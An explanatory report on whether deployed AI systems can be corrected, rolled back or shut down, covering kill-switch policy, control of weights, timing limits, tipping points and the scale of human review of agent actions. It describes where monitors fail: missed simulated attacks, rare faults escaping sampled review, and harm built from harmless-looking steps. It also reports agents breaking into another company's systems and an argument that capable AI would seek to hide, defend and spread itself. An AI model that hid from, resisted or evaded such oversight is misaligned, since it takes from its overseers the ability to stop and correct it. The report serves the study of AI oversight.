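# Feasibility limits of correcting, rolling back or shutting down deployed AI systems

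## What it takes to correct, roll back or shut down an AI system

After an artificial intelligence (AI) system has gone into use, its developer can still repair faults, limit what it may do, restore an earlier version or shut it down. In the summer of 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies that build the most advanced models to keep the technical means to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" them in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *AI models are escaping their cages*. It was still in committee in mid-September.

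In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, says that one big switch stops every machine in a factory, but that such a switch for AI is still more of an aspiration. Part of the reason is that an AI system in use has several parts, and different people hold them.

### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed system is an AI model together with the servers, software, permissions and users through which it acts in the world. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjusted during training until the model did its tasks well. The weights do nothing until servers, usually in a data centre, load them and use them to calculate each answer. Software around the model passes it the user's question, adds standing instructions, filters the answers and connects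 the model to tools. Permissions are the passwords, keys and access rights that let the system read files, send messages or spend money.

Permissions matter most for agents, AI systems that take actions through tools. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes agents with access to a user's computer, files and online services. One, the open-source program OpenClaw, runs on the user's machine, so the user holds that part of the system no matter who made the model it uses.

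Who controls the rest depends mainly on whether the developer has published the weights. A hosted model runs only on servers that its developer or the developer's cloud partners control. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it.

| Part | Who controls it: hosted model | Who controls it: open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, and any partner that holds a copy | Everyone who has downloaded them |
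| Servers | The developer or its cloud partner | Whoever runs the copy, or the cloud company that rents them the hardware |
| Software around the model | The developer for its own products, customers for theirs | Whoever runs the copy |
| Permissions | The users and firms that grant them; the developer can limit tools in its own products | The users and firms that grant them |
| Access for users | The developer, who can block accounts | Whoever runs the copy |

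Turning off a phone does not stop a hosted model that answers on it, because the model runs in a company's data centre. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point and adds that companies are reluctant to switch off models that bring in revenue. More than one organisation may also control a hosted model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for responding to incidents with advanced models, advises developers to bind any partner that holds the weights to follow the developer's decisions. It excludes open models because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". A cloud company could still stop copies of an open model that run on its hardware, and most large deployments run on cloud hardware.

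### Correction, restriction, rollback and shutdown

Take a shop that uses a chatbot to answer its customers.

- A correction removes a fault while the service continues. The chatbot quotes last year's returns policy, and the shop changes its instructions.
- A restriction limits who may use a system, how much, or for what. The shop lets the chatbot go on answering questions but takes away its permission to issue refunds.
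- A rollback is a return to an earlier version. A new release is rude to customers, so the shop goes back to last month's.
- A shutdown ends the operation of the system, for a time or for good. The shop turns the chatbot off and its staff answer the telephone.

The staff in the last case are the fallback, which is whatever does the work when the system is off. A fallback can be a weaker model, older software or people.

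An AI system can be restricted in many ways without being shut down completely. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking users, capping the number of requests per hour, filtering answers, shortening memory within a conversation, and limiting the tools a model may use. Their table also includes several degrees of shutdown, from withdrawing a model from the market, through cutting power to the machines that host it, to destroying the model. They want this range of options because a full shutdown hurts every customer, so a company with no other option will hesitate to use it, while a narrow restriction is easier to order as a precaution. Commercial products already offer such a range. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" with which an operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble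 to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The switch works by blocking the credentials that the agent needs.

A restriction on some users can become a shutdown for everyone when the developer can't identify those users. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut both models down globally, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts, citing an article by Alan Rozenshtein.

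### Five conditions for a feasible stop

Stopping an AI system takes more than a switch. An intervention is feasible when five conditions all hold: someone notices the fault, responders can reach every running copy, the intervention takes effect before the harm occurs, someone with authority orders it, and the loss from intervening is bearable. If any one of these fails, the attempt fails.

Faults can be hard to detect. O'Brien and colleagues note that some harms build up slowly and never look like an incident. Others look like ordinary work. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results do not show how often the monitor would miss everyday faults.

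Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a global one is almost impossible. The local case assumes that the defenders know where the system is running and can get to it. Unplugging one cable is already not enough to shut down a model served from many computers.

Authority is the condition engineers can do least about. Nitzberg points out that people have to decide when stopping a system is warranted, possibly before they have all the information. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks a company has "no prayer" of making a kill switch work unless it has the right policies in place beforehand.

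The reversal cost of a deployment is everything lost by undoing it, whoever bears the loss. Developers can lose revenue, reputation and customers who leave for a less cautious rival. Customers can lose products that stop working, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries lives could be lost too. Early shutdowns caused smaller losses. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it, so we can learn little from them about withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses have built on. Vermeer doubts that companies have the incentive to use a kill switch even where building one is easy.

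### The time condition

The requirement that the stop come before the harm can be written as an inequality. Start the clock when the fault begins. Then

detection time + decision time + execution time < time until serious harm,

or in symbols

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{execute}} < T_{\text{harm}}.$$

Detection time runs until a person or a monitoring program detects the fault. Decision time runs from then until someone with authority orders the stop or a preset rule triggers it. Execution time lasts until the last running copy stops. If any copy can't be reached, execution time has no upper bound and the inequality fails regardless of the other terms.

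The time available to stop a failure can be very short. In 2012 a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the firm $440 million in under an hour, an example that O'Brien and colleagues use to argue for automatic responses. OpenAI adopted a new procedure after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026. Axios reports that responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This usefully limits decision time, but in a failure as fast as Knight Capital's, 30 minutes would use up more than half the time available. In a slower failure, a 30-minute delay hardly matters. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though this is the company's own reconstruction.

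O'Brien and colleagues use an invented case to show how the terms interact. Soon after one in the morning, a hosted model begins to give irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests. Only about a tenth of those answers reach a person who could flag them, and the rest go straight into other software, so complaints can cover at most 1.5% of all answers. An automatic limit set at 3% can trip only once the share of bad answers has doubled to 30%, which takes about another hour. The limit then suspends the service for all but a few essential users. Staff finish their diagnosis by five. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the leader of the response team orders a full shutdown alone, because the company's written plan allows it. Detection and diagnosis take hours, but establishing who can order the shutdown takes almost no time because the plan already covers it.

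Each term in the inequality has its own remedy, and the remedies have drawbacks. An automatic trigger brings decision time close to zero. If it is too sensitive, though, it stops the service unnecessarily, or staff learn to ignore it if it only sounds an alarm. To shorten execution time, Nitzberg suggests building data-centre chips that need a message from the authorities every minute and stop working when it fails to arrive. A cap on the number of answers per hour acts on the other side of the inequality. It doesn't fix the fault, but harm accumulates more slowly, which leaves more time to detect the fault and respond.

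$T_{\text{harm}}$ also depends on which harms count as serious. *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) defines "effectively irreversible harm" as harm that nobody can feasibly undo well enough to restore equivalent function within the time horizons relevant to governance. A week of rude chatbot answers would not be serious by that standard. A bank that counts any loss to a customer as serious has far less time to act.

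### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold is the point past which nobody can correct, roll back or shut down a system in time, at a bearable cost or with the authority to do so. Thresholds come in four kinds.

An AI system crosses a technical threshold when people no longer have the means to stop it, because they can't see the fault, can't reach the copies or can't act fast enough. A developer who publishes a model's weights crosses one in an afternoon, because the developer can't recall the copies later.

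Undoing a deployment crosses a financial threshold when it costs more than those who would have to pay are able or willing to spend. That threshold gets closer as customers build products on the model and as investors fund data centres because of the revenue they expect from it.

An AI system passes a social threshold when people can no longer do without it because the older ways of doing the work are gone. For example, a hospital that has laid off the staff who did a task by hand cannot rehire them immediately when the software fails.

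The threshold is institutional when nobody has the power to order a stop, or when those who have it will not use it. Even if the shutdown mechanism works, a regulator may lack the legal basis to order its use, and a company may not use it for fear of its competitors.

Matter, energy, distance and time fix some of these thresholds, while others depend on money, skills, rules or willingness and move when those change. Several together can produce lock-in, where a deployment continues because reversing it would take more than the people able to do so can or will commit. Nobody has reliably estimated where such thresholds lie for society as a whole. In *Silicon Boundaries*, Thomä and Caldecott (2026) borrow the idea of planetary boundaries from environmental science, but concede that the comparison with carbon is loose because the effects of computing depend on how people deploy it and how society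 responds, as well as on its volume.

### Sourbut's answer to "can't we just unplug it?"

Officials at the British foreign ministry once put the question to Oliver Sourbut in its plainest form: if AI gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it? His written answer, *Can't we just unplug it?*, is an early systematic statement of the problem. Sourbut sets aside whether a system would have a motive to avoid shutdown and asks what makes anything hard to stop, drawing his examples from floods, banks and ant colonies as much as from computers. He names six properties:

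- Rapidity: the system gains power or impact faster than people can react, like a flash flood.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice the growing power, or they see the power and miss the harm it will do. His examples include coups that involve treachery and pathogens lying dormant in a reservoir.
- Robustness: the system has no single point of failure, so whoever wants to stop it must find every part and deal with each. The internet is like this.
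- Dependence: other valuable things rest on the system, as they do on large banks and energy supply, and the people who value them have a reason to oppose its removal.
- Defence: the system can act against an attempt to stop it, by means that run from weapons to public relations and legal protection.
- Expansionism: the system copies itself, spreads or grows, like an invasive species. Such growth is often imperceptible at first and then rapid, and it tends to bring the other properties with it.

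The properties come in degrees, and enough of any one makes a system hard to stop. Rapidity and imperceptibility make it harder to detect a problem and act in time, robustness and expansionism make it harder to reach the system, and dependence increases the loss from shutting it down. None of the properties corresponds to the fifth condition, authority, though Sourbut does ask who the "we" is that intends to do the unplugging and says that much more could be said about it. He also calls his list incomplete and claims little novelty for it. His argument rests on analogies, which show that such properties have made other things hard to stop but cannot show how strongly a given AI system has them.

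Most of the six properties can arise without resistance from the system itself. Robustness comes from ordinary good engineering, since software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious defect and plan for someone cutting the power, on purpose or by accident. Companies competing for customers have similar reasons to make their products fast and indispensable. Expansion can happen because software is easy to copy and people copy it. However, Sourbut thinks that a sufficiently capable system would have its own incentive to acquire imperceptibility, defence and expansion, and that developers' incentives to build in these three are more mixed.

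A reader of the same essay on the forum LessWrong, where it appears as *Un-unpluggability*, objected that these were all familiar worries about a model's abilities outrunning its safety training. In a reply that is apparently his own, Sourbut agreed about some forms of defence and many routes to replication. He argued that dependence, imperceptibility and robustness are different because they can arise through human activity and describe a system's relation to the society around it. Two copies of the same weights could therefore differ completely in how hard they are to switch off. Sourbut expected dependence to cause the earliest trouble, with people's emotional attachment to AI systems mattering perhaps as much as money.

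## Limits set by physical processes and limits set by human systems

Physics sets some of the thresholds for stopping an AI system, and people set the others. In a March 2026 report, Thomä and Caldecott similarly distinguish the planet's environmental limits from limits on how much AI a society can absorb, which they call Silicon Boundaries. Thomä runs Theia Finance Labs, a research organisation, and Caldecott directs the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group.

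### Planetary boundaries and Silicon Boundaries

Planetary boundaries are limits on nine kinds of environmental change, including global warming, ocean acidification and changes to fresh water. Humanity is in a "safe operating space" while it stays within all nine, because the environment then remains stable enough for societies to rely on. Thomä and Caldecott reproduce a 2025 assessment that puts humanity outside seven of the nine.

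Silicon Boundaries apply the same idea to society. Each boundary is a point past which the instability added by AI and related technologies, such as social media, outweighs their benefits. Thomä and Caldecott argue that societies need trust, working institutions, an economy open to most people and a reasonably healthy population, and that AI can erode all of these. Using too little AI also has downsides, including data centre investments that lose their value.

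A Silicon Boundary differs from the point at which a system can no longer be stopped. A society may cross the boundary and still be able to switch off the system responsible, and a system that does no harm may be impossible to withdraw. The two coincide where crossing the boundary causes a change that nobody can undo, which Thomä and Caldecott expect in some cases.

In Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), Thomä argues that the crucial difference between AI and the environment is what determines their thresholds. Climate science has fairly clear physical thresholds, such as the point at which ice sheets become unstable, which people cannot negotiate. For AI, the thresholds depend on how people use it, which safeguards and alternatives they have, and how society responds. Regulation, digital literacy and robust institutions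 increase the amount of AI that society can absorb before becoming unstable. That amount falls when institutions weaken or when companies design products to exploit people's vulnerabilities.

Suppose two towns use the same software to check every prescription, but only one has kept enough pharmacists to do the checks by hand for a week. An outage would be a nuisance in that town but dangerous in the other.

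Version 0.1 of the framework has nine categories, ranging from information integrity and health to financial stability and the environment. These contain over thirty individual boundaries according to the report, and the project's website now lists 45. Two entries directly concern stopping AI. Under rights, consent and human dignity, Thomä and Caldecott list systems with "no single point of deactivation", such as agents that run on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. Under safety and security, they list agents that spread beyond the capacity of institutions to monitor or contain them.

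None of these entries has a measured threshold. Thomä and Caldecott promise definitions and thresholds for version 1, and the project's website describes that work as under way. A chart comparing carbon with silicon gives a limit of 1.5°C for carbon and question marks for silicon. Thomä and Caldecott also concede that nobody knows at what level the total costs of these technologies exceed the benefits. They argue, correctly, that unsettled science does not mean the boundaries don't exist, but it doesn't establish that they exist either. For now, the framework lists things worth measuring, and a regulator can't use it to tell how close a country is to any of the boundaries.

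### How a system can tip and stay tipped

Thomä and Caldecott warn that crossing a boundary could set off a tipping point. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) reserve that term for changes with three properties: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold at which a small push has a large effect, and persistence, meaning the system doesn't go back on its own. People often use the term more loosely, for any large change.

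The loop gain, $g$, measures the strength of a feedback. Each change causes a further change $g$ times as large. With $g = 0.5$, an initial change of 1 leads to further changes of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total levels off at 2. With $g$ above 1, each change is larger than the last, and the total grows until something else stops it.

A short textbook equation has all three properties:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a + x - x^3$$

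Here $x$ is the state of the system, $a$ is the outside pressure on it, and $dx/dt$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. The term $x$ is the feedback, which pushes the system further from zero. The term $-x^3$ pushes it back towards zero, weakly when $x$ is near zero and strongly when it is further away. Zero is a midpoint, so a negative $x$ means a low level of whatever $x$ measures.

The system is at rest when the right-hand side equals zero, which happens when $a = x^3 - x$. When $a = 0$, it has three rest points: −1, 0 and 1. The point at 0 is unstable because any small push away from it grows. A small push away from −1 or 1 dies out, so the system settles at one of those two.

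If $x$ starts at −1 and $a$ rises slowly, the lower resting point and the unstable one move towards each other and meet where $1 - 3x^2 = 0$, at $x = -1/\sqrt{3}$, or about −0.577. Putting that value into $a = x^3 - x$ gives $a = 2/(3\sqrt{3})$, about 0.385. Above this value the lower resting point no longer exists, and $x$ rises to the upper one. If $a$ is then lowered, $x$ returns only when $a$ falls below about −0.385, where the upper resting point disappears in the same way.

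| Value of $a$, in order | Where $x$ settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 |
| −0.4 | −1.16 |

The value 0 appears twice in the table, with opposite results. This is hysteresis, which means that the system does not return to its old state when the cause of the change returns to its old level. Undoing the jump requires pushing $a$ well past the point where it started.

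Greenland's ice sheet is an example of a limit set by physical processes. According to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), lost ice would grow back only if the global temperature fell below its pre-industrial level, and far more slowly than it melts.

Slow recovery alone isn't hysteresis, though. If $x$ would drift back to −1 given enough time at $a = 0$, waiting would be enough. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a mathematical model of AI's effect on people's capacity to adapt, includes a case where waiting fails. After a long enough period of heavy AI use, that capacity keeps falling even when use returns to its starting level, and recovery requires direct investment in people's abilities or some other change in conditions.

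### What $x$ and $a$ could mean for AI

For AI adoption, $x$ could be the share of some kind of work that people do with AI, and $a$ the advantage of using AI over working without it. The advantage would include price, quality and whatever an employer or regulator requires. The feedback would be anything that makes AI harder to give up the more people use it, such as skills fading without practice.

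*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which each simulated person works either alone or with AI, occasionally compares results with someone else, and may copy that person's way of working. In the model, people gain skill when they work alone and lose it when they rely on AI. AI-assisted work also loses value as more people produce similar things, which has an effect in the opposite direction.

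On the model's scale, the unaided work of a fully skilled person is worth 1. In the simplest version, most people work without AI until its benefit reaches about 0.925, when the population switches to heavy use. It switches back only after the benefit falls to about 0.325. Between those values, either state can last, and the population's history determines which one it is in.

This gap is much smaller when the model tracks each person's skill separately, because people who keep working alone stay skilled and others still have a reason to copy them. If skills adapt about as fast as people change their way of working, the two switching points are about 0.79 and 0.96. If skills adapt nearly three times as fast, the gap closes and there is no hysteresis. So even if the model's mechanism is right, the size of the effect depends on how often people reconsider their use of AI, which probably differs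 a lot between a student and a hospital.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) found that a temporary advantage for AI can have a lasting effect in a model of AI adoption. Lambiotte doubled the benefit of AI from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, then restored it to 0.6. After a short boost, people returned to working alone. After a boost longer than about 16 times the average interval between people's decisions, they generally stayed with AI. If people reconsider once a week, that is about four months.

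Lambiotte also found that the faster people relearn, the less AI's benefit has to fall before they stop relying on it. In a version of the model where people change only by imitation, a population that relies on AI goes back when the benefit falls below 0.32. When people relearn twice as fast, it goes back at 0.49. Better training could therefore shift this threshold, which illustrates Thomä's claim that thresholds in human systems can move. *The partial adoption trap* (2026), a model of AI in health care, also has a movable tipping point. The share of organisations that must adopt AI fully before the rest follow shrinks as the benefit to the whole health system grows.

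All these numbers follow from rules the modellers chose. Nobody has yet traced such a curve for real AI adoption, and there are several obstacles to doing so.

The most basic requirement for testing reversibility is that conditions reverse. Without prior knowledge of a system, researchers generally can't tell whether it has passed a tipping point until they reverse the pressure on it and see whether it returns to its earlier state. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a study by Rosier and coauthors for this point. AI has mostly become cheaper and more capable, so there has been little reversal to observe.

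The reversal would also have to be slow. In Lambiotte's simulations, a quick rise and fall in the benefit makes the gap look much wider than it is, because people take time to respond. When the benefit rises over two years and later falls at the same rate, adoption passes the halfway mark at 1.11 on the way up and 0.19 on the way down. A sweep more than 30 times slower gives 0.86 and 0.45, close to the true values. With weekly decisions, that sweep would take about 70 years in each direction.

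Using a single variable $a$ for the axis is a simplification. Abrams and colleagues list six factors that affect the adoption of electric cars, including price, charging stations and the cost of petrol, and point out that the threshold for each depends on the other five. Similarly, someone who varied only the price of AI would find different thresholds in a firm that requires its use and a firm that only allows it. Experiments so far don't settle what the axis should measure, because most of them, as Frigerio and colleagues note, measure fairly short-term effects.

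AI adoption may also have no sharp threshold. Abrams and colleagues think smartphones had strong network effects and became hard to give up without ever passing a tipping point in the strict sense. AI could become just as hard to withdraw through a gradual rise in dependence, without a sudden jump that people would notice as a warning.

### Sorting the limits on stopping AI

Physical limits are those that no decision can change when an intervention is needed, while people can still change human-set limits at that point. Some limits are mixed, because people could have changed them years earlier but no longer can.

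| Limit | Kind | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a stop signal to arrive | Physical | Very little, but it is already short |
| Time to repair or restart equipment | Physical | Spare parts and simpler designs, prepared in advance |
| Power and chips for a fallback | Physical on the day | Capacity that someone has built or reserved |
| Number and location of copies | Physical on the day | Earlier decisions about who may hold a copy |
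| Authority to order a stop | Human-set | A law, a contract or a written plan |
| Money to cover the loss | Human-set | A budget, insurance or public support |
| Skill to work without the system | Human-set, but slow | Training and regular practice |
| Habit | Human-set, but slow | Using the alternative often enough to trust it |
| Replacement capacity | Mixed | Years of investment before anyone needs it |

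Signal travel time is the most purely physical limit in the table and probably the least important. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a command takes roughly a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth. Even with equipment delays, this is far shorter than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm.

Power and chips are more important physical limits. When a company stops a large model and sends its customers' requests to an older one, the older model needs servers too. If all the servers available to the company are busy, a management decision can't add more that afternoon, so the company can only choose whose requests to drop. Copies of a model also impose a physical limit, because each is on particular machines in particular places and responders have to reach all of them.

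Replacement capacity belongs in both groups. Suppose a city uses an AI system to answer emergency calls and has closed its old control room. Building a new one and training the staff would take two years. On the day the system fails, the missing control room is a physical obstacle, just as a broken cable would be, but the council could have prevented it by funding a new control room two years earlier.

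What matters in a case like this is how long it takes to move the limit and how much time is left:

$$T_{\text{move}} < T_{\text{left}}$$

For the city, $T_{\text{move}}$ is two years, so the condition holds if the council acts three years before the failure but not if it waits until the day of the failure.

Definitions of irreversibility in climate science also depend on time. Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 articles in which reversibility was an important idea and found that only a quarter defined it. They also cite two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The older one defines a change as irreversible if recovery takes much longer than the change did, while the newer one compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest".

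The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose a company replaces its telephone staff with AI in a month and would need a year to hire and train new people. The change is irreversible by the older definition, because undoing it takes twelve times as long as making it. Under the newer definition, it is irreversible for a manager who must restore the service this week but reversible for an owner who plans ten years ahead. Both definitions count only recovery through natural processes. Someone has to decide to rehire staff, so for AI the relevant time is how long recovery takes once someone has decided to pay for it.

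Abrams and colleagues treat persistence as a matter of degree. Melted ice sheets and extinct species are effectively gone for good. An energy system built around fossil fuels can be replaced, but doing so is slow and very expensive. The users of a messaging platform can leave fairly quickly if enough of them agree where to go. Abrams and colleagues recommend preventing changes like the loss of ice sheets, whereas changes like the adoption of a messaging platform leave room to try something and adjust. A chatbot that people use for fun is probably close to the messaging platform, and the city's emergency line is closer to the energy system.

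### How well the distinction holds up

Thomä's contrast between climate and AI overstates how far climate limits are physical. His examples of physical thresholds include 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming, but governments chose those figures as targets in the 2015 Paris Agreement, based on both scientific evidence and how much risk they would accept. There is no physical boundary at 1.5 degrees between safe and dangerous warming. People also choose the period over which to count damage. Buhr and colleagues cite two influential studies of climate tipping points that separate a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

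Physical thresholds can also move. According to Abrams and colleagues, the Amazon rainforest might survive the loss of half its trees or collapse after losing a fifth, depending on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire. In human systems, thresholds also depend on how people respond to warnings, payments and orders. A hospital that reads a forecast about dependence on AI, for example, may decide to keep its staff. For this reason, Abrams and colleagues rate thresholds in social systems as the least sharp of all. Such responses also make forecasts about these thresholds hard to test, because a warning that people act on will look wrong afterwards.

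In an AI incident, a limit set by people can be hard to remove in time, even when removing it is simple. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical night-time incident, a response team without the written plan would lack only permission to act. One telephone call could settle that, but if nobody answered, the model would keep running. In a failure as fast as Knight Capital's, missing permission would prevent a timely response just as a severed cable would.

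Limits set by human systems can last longer than physical ones. Technicians may replace a damaged cable within a day, while a legislature may need years to give a regulator the power to order a shutdown.

People can also present one kind of limit as the other. Buhr and colleagues point out that "irreversible" sometimes means that those involved have judged a change too costly to reverse. A company that says it cannot switch off an AI system may lack the technical means, or it may have them but be unwilling to bear the loss. Engineers can work on the missing means, but if the company is unwilling, someone must cover the loss or have the power to force a shutdown.

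## When people can no longer check what a system does

People can correct a fault only after someone notices it. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the person who asked can read it and complain. But an agent may take hundreds of steps between human instructions, and most of what it produces goes into files, servers and other programs. People can notice its faults only if they have enough time to look for them.

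### How many reviewers full checking takes

The number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment is

$$R = \frac{N \times a \times s \times m}{60}$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $a$ the actions each takes per hour, $s$ the share of actions that a person reviews, and $m$ the minutes per review.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each agent takes 60 actions an hour, together they take 1.8 million, and checking every action for one minute would require 30,000 reviewers working at once. Because the agents also work at night and at weekends, the company would have to employ about 126,000 reviewers on 40-hour weeks to cover all 168 hours of the week.

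Sixty actions an hour is a guess, but it is probably not wildly off. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If the same 30,000 agents made those decisions, working all month, each made about 45 an hour. Checking every decision would still take more than 22,000 people at a time.

The assumption that a review takes one minute is more doubtful. A reviewer can see in a minute that a command deletes a folder, but whether the deletion is a mistake depends on what the agent was doing beforehand. Reviewers have also lost some shortcuts. In *Ignore the Writing*, an opinion paper on scientific peer review, Kostakos (2026) points out that reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a thorough description as a sign of thorough method. AI now supplies both on demand, so a reviewer has to examine the work itself.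 If each review takes five minutes, the number of reviewers needed rises from 30,000 to 150,000.

### Sampling, and reviewing only risky actions

A company can reduce $s$, the share of actions that people check, instead of hiring more reviewers. If people check a random 1% of actions for a minute each, 300 reviewers at a time are enough. But any single harmful action then has a 99% chance of escaping review. If a fault occurs $k$ times, the chance that the sample includes at least one instance is $1 - 0.99^k$.

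| Times the fault occurs | Chance that a 1% sample includes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Sampling therefore works well for common faults. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 actions would occur 180 times an hour on this platform, and a reviewer would find it in about half an hour on average. A fault that occurs once a day would take about 100 days to turn up in the sample, which makes sampling close to useless if the fault is as serious as an agent deleting a customer's records.

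The same 300 people could instead review only risky actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If these make up 1 in 1,000 actions, reviewers can spend ten minutes on each. But only software can pick them out of 1.8 million actions an hour. Reviewers never see a harmful action that the software classes as safe, or harm that builds up through many steps that each look harmless.

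Most of the actions reviewers see will be fine. Suppose 1 action in 100,000 is harmful and the software catches every one. Of the 1,800 actions it sends reviewers each hour, 18 would be harmful. Reviewers would be right to approve 99 out of 100, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

Anthropic's system sends people far less than this. Raj reports that an online monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 decisions over the month. A separate offline monitor examines activity afterwards. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. Reviewing those 50 at an hour each would occupy one or two employees, while reading all 100,000 at ten minutes each would occupy more than 400.

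According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic judges its oversight by coverage, latency and escalation rate, which are roughly how much activity the monitors check, how soon they check it and how much they pass on. None of these measures how many harmful actions the monitors let through. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well, which is Anthropic's view of individual agents, or that the monitors miss many harmful actions.

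### What reviewers did when the work doubled

The best record of human checking under this kind of pressure comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

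He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person began using AI tools, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output per developer by a factor of about 1.5. The raw average rose more, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, partly because of changes that affected the whole company.

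Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so each reviewer's reading probably more than doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
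| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work than before. Even so, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

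The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. This is consistent with rubber-stamping, but the records can't establish it, because a reviewer may also read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. Reviewers also did not give AI-written code less attention than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments.

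The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects and later maintenance problems do not show up in reverts. A revert is a small rollback, and it happens only after someone has noticed a fault. Since fewer people were checking the code, the lower revert rate could mean that the code was good or that more of its faults went unnoticed.

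The review figures are also trends at one company, which had generous AI budgets and a public target, and He and colleagues do not claim that AI use alone caused them. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic too.

Experiments give more direct evidence of whether people check what they accept. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and coauthors, cited by He and colleagues, knowledge workers using AI did worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This could happen because people accepted wrong answers without checking them, or because they checked and missed the errors. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by planting known faults in AI output and recording how long each reviewer spent on it.

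Some users choose to stop checking individual steps. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that in roughly 20% of sessions, users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it carry out every action without asking them first. The share rises as users gain experience. It is unclear from usage data whether these users have learned that the agent is reliable or are just tired of clicking "approve".

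### From alert to pause

Even a company that monitors everything has to turn an alert into a decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, set out how this should work for the models the company is training and testing:

1. Small detection programs inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its written reasoning.
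2. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.
3. For the most serious alerts, the 30-minute limit on ruling out a false alarm then begins.

The 30 minutes allowed for the alert start when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, which may be long after the activity began. In the terms of the time inequality, detection time has two parts:

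$$T_{\text{detect}} = T_{\text{surface}} + T_{\text{alert}}$$

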